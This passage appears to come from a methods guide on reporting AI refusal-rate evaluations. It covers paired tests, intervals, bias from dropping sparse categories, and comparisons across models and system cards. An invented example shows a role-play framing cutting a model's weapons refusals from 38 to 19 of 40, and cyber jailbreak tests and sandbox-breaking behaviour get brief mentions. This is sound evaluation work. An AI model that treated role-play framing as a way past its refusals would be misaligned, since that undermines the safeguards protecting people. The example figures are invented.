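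An evaluator reporting a before-and-after test should publish the number of refusals lost and the number gained, as Dahir does for each model, because the totals alone don't determine the test's result. Suppose a model refuses 36 of 40 prompts before a change and 28 afterwards. It may have lost eight refusals and gained none, or lost 12 and gained four. McNemar's test gives p = 0.008 in the first case and p = 0.077 in the second.

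The best supplement is a file with one row per response, containing a prompt identifier, the category, the condition, each judge's label and any error code. Readers can use it to apply a different minimum, merge categories or recalculate any test. The file can omit the responses, which Dahir withholds because some may be harmful.

### What dropping cells does to an average

The six refusal rates in the example grid average 58.3%. Leaving out the two sparse rows raises the average to 86.3%, which makes the same model look much more likely to refuse.

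If an evaluator drops a share f of the categories, the average changes by

f × (average of the kept categories − average of the dropped categories)

Here f, the share of categories dropped, is one third. The kept categories average 86.25% and the dropped ones 2.5%, so dropping them raises the average by 27.9 points. A minimum refusal count removes the categories where the model refuses least, so if categories are equal in size, it can only raise the average or leave it unchanged. Dropping categories at random would cause no bias on average.

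These two rows can stay in the average refusal rate because both meet the proposed rule for reporting a rate. The correct average is 58.3%. The 86.3% figure is the average for categories in which the model refuses often, and anyone who publishes it should label it that way.

Averages can also change when an evaluator follows good advice and adds prompts to sparse cells. Suppose the evaluator adds 235 professional advice prompts to obtain more refusals, and refusals in that category rise to 14 of 275 prompts. The average of the six category rates is still 58%, but the share of all prompts that the model refused falls from 58% to 32%, because more than half of the prompts now come from that category. An evaluator who adds prompts to selected cells should give each category a fixed weight in the average.

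López-Ávila and colleagues measure general harmfulness as the mean of the unsafe-response rates on three benchmarks, but their script averages whichever scores are present, so a missing score can change the average without anyone deciding to. For a comparison method, they cite published rates of 9.14%, 0.32% and 7.35%, which average 5.6%. The script would give 3.8% if the first score were missing and 8.2% if the second were missing. Their audit found more than 100 missing refusal-score files for each benchmark. They therefore rightly show the average refusal score only where all three parts exist.

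### Comparing models with different missing cells

Suppose the example grid belongs to Model A, and Model B takes the same test.

| Category | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 38/40 (95%) | 34/40 (85%) |
| Computer intrusion | 36/40 (90%) | 32/40 (80%) |
| Hate speech | 34/40 (85%) | 30/40 (75%) |
| Self-harm instructions | 30/40 (75%) | 28/40 (70%) |
| Regulated professional advice | 2/40 (5%) | 12/40 (30%) |
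| Political persuasion | 0/40 (0%) | 10/40 (25%) |
| Average of all six | 58.3% | 60.8% |
| Average of cells with at least 10 refusals | 86.3% | 60.8% |
| Average of the four cells that qualify for both | 86.3% | 77.5% |

Over all six categories, Model B refuses slightly more often. If each model's average includes only cells with at least ten refusals, Model A appears to lead by 25 points, because this cutoff excludes its two lowest scores but not Model B's. If Model B refused one fewer political request, its political cell would also be excluded, and its average would rise from 60.8% to 68.0%.

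One remedy is to compare the models only on the cells that qualify for both. Here that gives Model A a lead of 9 points, but it excludes the two categories in which Model B refuses more. The set of shared cells also shrinks as more models are compared. If each of 20 models lacked a different random tenth of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, only about five categories would have results for every model. Missing cells usually overlap more than that, but adding one model to a leaderboard could still change the scores of all the others.

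Another remedy is to calculate bounds. If Model B's self-harm run had failed, its true rate there could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its average over all six categories would be between 49.2% and 65.8%. Model A's 58.3% falls inside that range, so we could not tell which model has the higher average. With six categories, each missing one widens the range by about 17 points, so bounds are useful only when few cells are missing or the models differ greatly.

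Testers of Claude Fable 5 used a similar approach. The model has filters that block some requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published both a blended score, which included the older model's answers, and a stricter score, which counted every refusal as a failure. Another company, Artificial Analysis, published only blended scores, with the older model answering about 8% of tasks. If all tasks had equal weight and each answer was either right or wrong, counting those answers as failures would lower the score by at most about 8 points. Publishing both scores is better because the blended score reflects what a user receives, while the stricter one is closer to what the new model does alone.

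Bounds don't work for every missing statistic. The professional advice row's interval of 16% to 100% could serve as bounds on the share of refusals lost in a role-play. But that share is undefined for the political persuasion row, and filling in 0% and then 100% would treat it as if it had an unknown value.

The third option is to publish no overall average. This makes sense for conditional measures, since the qualifying categories differ between models and the refusals within them may be of different kinds. It is also right when the categories use different scales, because an average of their scores would have no clear meaning. Anthropic, for example, grades long conversations against separate criteria for each risk area and warns readers not to compare scores across areas.

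The best summary of refusal rates is usually an average over every category with enough prompts, regardless of how many refusals it has, with the same weights for every model. For the share of refusals lost, the evaluator can compare two models on the cells that are scorable for both, report the number of those cells, and leave out the overall ranking. If the table doesn't include an average, readers will calculate their own, so the caption should explain which cells they can combine.

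### What readers can recover from published results

Readers can recover the count from a published percentage if they know the denominator, n, and the rounding is fine enough. Consecutive counts differ by 100/n percentage points, so a percentage with two decimal places identifies the count for any n up to 10,000, while a whole percentage does so only for n up to 100.

*HealMed* passes this test. It reports refusal rates to two decimal places and gives the number of responses behind them. It doesn't include intervals, but readers can calculate them. For example, GPT-4o's refusal rate of 2.00% in Zulu is 8 of 400 responses, which gives a Wilson interval of 1.0% to 3.9%.

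They can also run a test that isn't in the paper. GPT-4o refused no English questions, and the other languages use translations of the same questions, so all eight of its Zulu refusals were to questions it didn't refuse in English. This gives p = 0.008. The six Swahili refusals give p = 0.031. Neither result is significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight translated languages, which requires p below 0.00625. But nearly all of the model's refusals were in those two languages, which would be very unlikely by chance if the refusals were independent. They may not be, because the model could have refused some of the same questions in both languages. Checking this would require a file with one row per response.

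*Safety for Whom?* also lists the number of prompts in every test, so readers can calculate the intervals it omits. Before training, Qwen3-8B refused five of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (2.00%), with a Wilson interval from 0.9% to 4.6%. After one version of the training, it refused 185 (74.00%), an increase large enough to be recognized as real without an interval.

Smaller differences need more care, because intervals computed over the prompts don't include the variation between training runs. López-Ávila and colleagues repeated three of their training recipes with a second random seed, and refusal rates on the safe XSTest prompts differed by up to 8 points between seeds.

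Their benchmark average, which the same training reduced from 26.26% to 0.14%, is much less informative than the individual rates. The three benchmarks have 602, 313 and 2,000 prompts, so an average of 0.14% could mean three unsafe responses or six, depending on which benchmarks they came from. Readers can't calculate an interval without the separate rates.

Developers' system cards cover far more prompts but are harder to check. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 combines results from 16 policy areas and seven languages into one rate per model and setting. It gives separate single-turn tables for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating, but not for illegal substances, the area responsible for most of the model's 1.67-point shortfall against Claude Opus 5. If all areas had the same number of prompts, the shortfall in illegal substances would be 13 to 27 points. Readers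 have to guess at this figure, although it is much more important than the overall change.

Most of the card's percentages have a margin of error, but those at exactly 0% or 100% have none. Some margins also go above 100% or below 0%. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate for child safety on Claude.ai is 99.98% plus or minus 0.05 points, and Opus 5's refusal rate for harmless requests about disordered eating is 0.01% plus or minus 0.02 points. Wilson intervals would fix both problems.

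The missing margins matter most in the smaller tests. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm on Claude.ai, the earlier Claude Fable 5 responded appropriately 100% of the time, with no margin reported, and Fable 5.1 did so 94% of the time, plus or minus 7 points. Without a system prompt, Fable 5's margin on this test was 14 points, which implies a sample equivalent to about 48 independent conversations if that is a 95% margin. If all 48 responses were appropriate, the lower limit would be about 93%, so the difference between the two models could easily be chance.

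Fable 5.1 also refused 0% of harmless requests when tested without a system prompt. The tables don't include prompt counts, so readers can't calculate an upper limit directly. The model's result on Claude.ai, 0.34% plus or minus 0.06 points, suggests a sample equivalent to about 36,000 independent responses. If the other test was as large, the true rate is below about 0.01%. Printing the count would have made it obvious how impressive this result is.

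The card handles untested cells well. Claude Mythos 5 has no results for Claude.ai because the model isn't available there, and the card gives this reason in the captions. The card also gives usable counts for some tests. A new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and the political bias test has 1,350 pairs of prompts. The refusal rates on those pairs, 2.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 5.1% for Mythos 5, therefore come to about 57 and 138 refusals in 2,700 prompts.

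Percentage changes are less informative without a baseline. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If all the blocks were in those two areas, about three-quarters of the earlier ones must have been in cybersecurity. But these figures don't show how often users were blocked before or after. In a small test, a 60% fall could be a drop from 10 blocks to 4, which chance could explain.

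Readers can sometimes tell that a comparison holds without knowing the counts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models received the same requests, there were at least 59 requests, because no smaller number could produce both percentages. Even with only 59, the Wilson intervals would be 82% to 96% for Astra and 47% to 71% for Sol, which don't overlap. The improvement is therefore hard to attribute to chance unless many of the requests were variations on one another. Readers could not have judged a 5-point difference this way.

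### The example grid as a published table

The table below adds an invented role-play test and an unchanged rerun of the original prompts to the example grid. "Lost" means the model refused a prompt at baseline but not in the second run, and "gained" means the reverse.

| Category | Baseline refusals (95% interval) | Role-play refusals | Lost / gained | p | Share lost in role-play (95% interval) | Lost in unchanged rerun |
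|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 38/40 (83.1% to 99.4%) | 19/40 | 19 / 0 | <0.001 | 50% (33% to 67%) | 1 of 38 |
| Computer intrusion | 36/40 (76.3% to 97.2%) | 28/40 | 9 / 1 | 0.021 | 25% (12% to 42%) | 2 of 36 |
| Hate speech | 34/40 (70.2% to 94.3%) | 32/40 | 4 / 2 | 0.69 | 12% (3% to 27%) | 3 of 34 |
| Self-harm instructions (a) | 30/40 (58.8% to 87.3%) | 30/40 | 3 / 3 | 1 | 10% (2% to 27%) | 4 of 30 |
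| Regulated professional advice (b) | 2/40 (0.6% to 16.9%) | 0/40 | 2 / 0 | Too few (c) | Too few (c) | 1 of 2 |
| Political persuasion (b) | 0/40 (0% to 8.8%) | 0/40 | 0 / 0 | Too few (c) | Undefined (d) | None to lose |
| Average of all six | 58.3% | 45.4% | | | Not calculated (e) | |

The evaluator tested one model with no system prompt, using 40 different prompts per category and collecting one response to each prompt in each run. All intervals are Clopper-Pearson. P-values are from two-sided McNemar tests, and a Bonferroni correction for the six planned tests requires p below 0.0083. In each run, the evaluator sent 240 prompts and judged 240 responses, with no blocks or errors. A file of labels for every response accompanies the table.

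(a) This row has exactly the minimum of 30 refusals for reporting a share.

(b) There was no positive control for this category, so the low rate could reflect the developer's policy or a missing safeguard.

(c) The rule, set before testing, requires 10 baseline refusals for a test of a fall and 30 for a share.

(d) The model refused nothing at baseline, so the share would be zero divided by zero.

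(e) Only four of the six categories have a share to average.

With the role-play, the model dropped 12% of its hate speech refusals and 10% of its self-harm refusals. The rerun column shows that it dropped almost the same number when nothing had changed, so neither figure is evidence that the role-play had an effect.

### Matching the sentences to the table

More people will read the summary than the notes, so it needs the same care. In a correction to the section on alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to an absence of refusals. The sentences on the left below are easy to write from the example table, but the data support only those on the right.

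| Overclaim | What the data allow |
|---|---|
| The role-play removed all refusals of professional advice requests. | The model refused 2 of 40 professional advice requests before the change and 0 of 40 after it, which is too few to test. |
| The model has no safeguard against political persuasion. | The model refused 0 of 40 political persuasion requests, so its true rate is probably below 9%. Without a positive control, the reason is unknown. |
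| The model refuses 86% of harmful requests. | The model's refusal rate averages 58% over all six categories, and 86% over the four in which it refuses most. |
| Role-play weakens the model's safeguards in every category. | Refusals of weapons requests fell from 38 to 19 of 40. A fall from 36 to 28 for computer intrusion was not significant after correction for six tests. |
| Self-harm safeguards are unaffected by role-play. | The model refused 30 of 40 self-harm requests both times. It lost three refusals in the role-play and four in an unchanged rerun, so the test found no effect but can't exclude a small one. |
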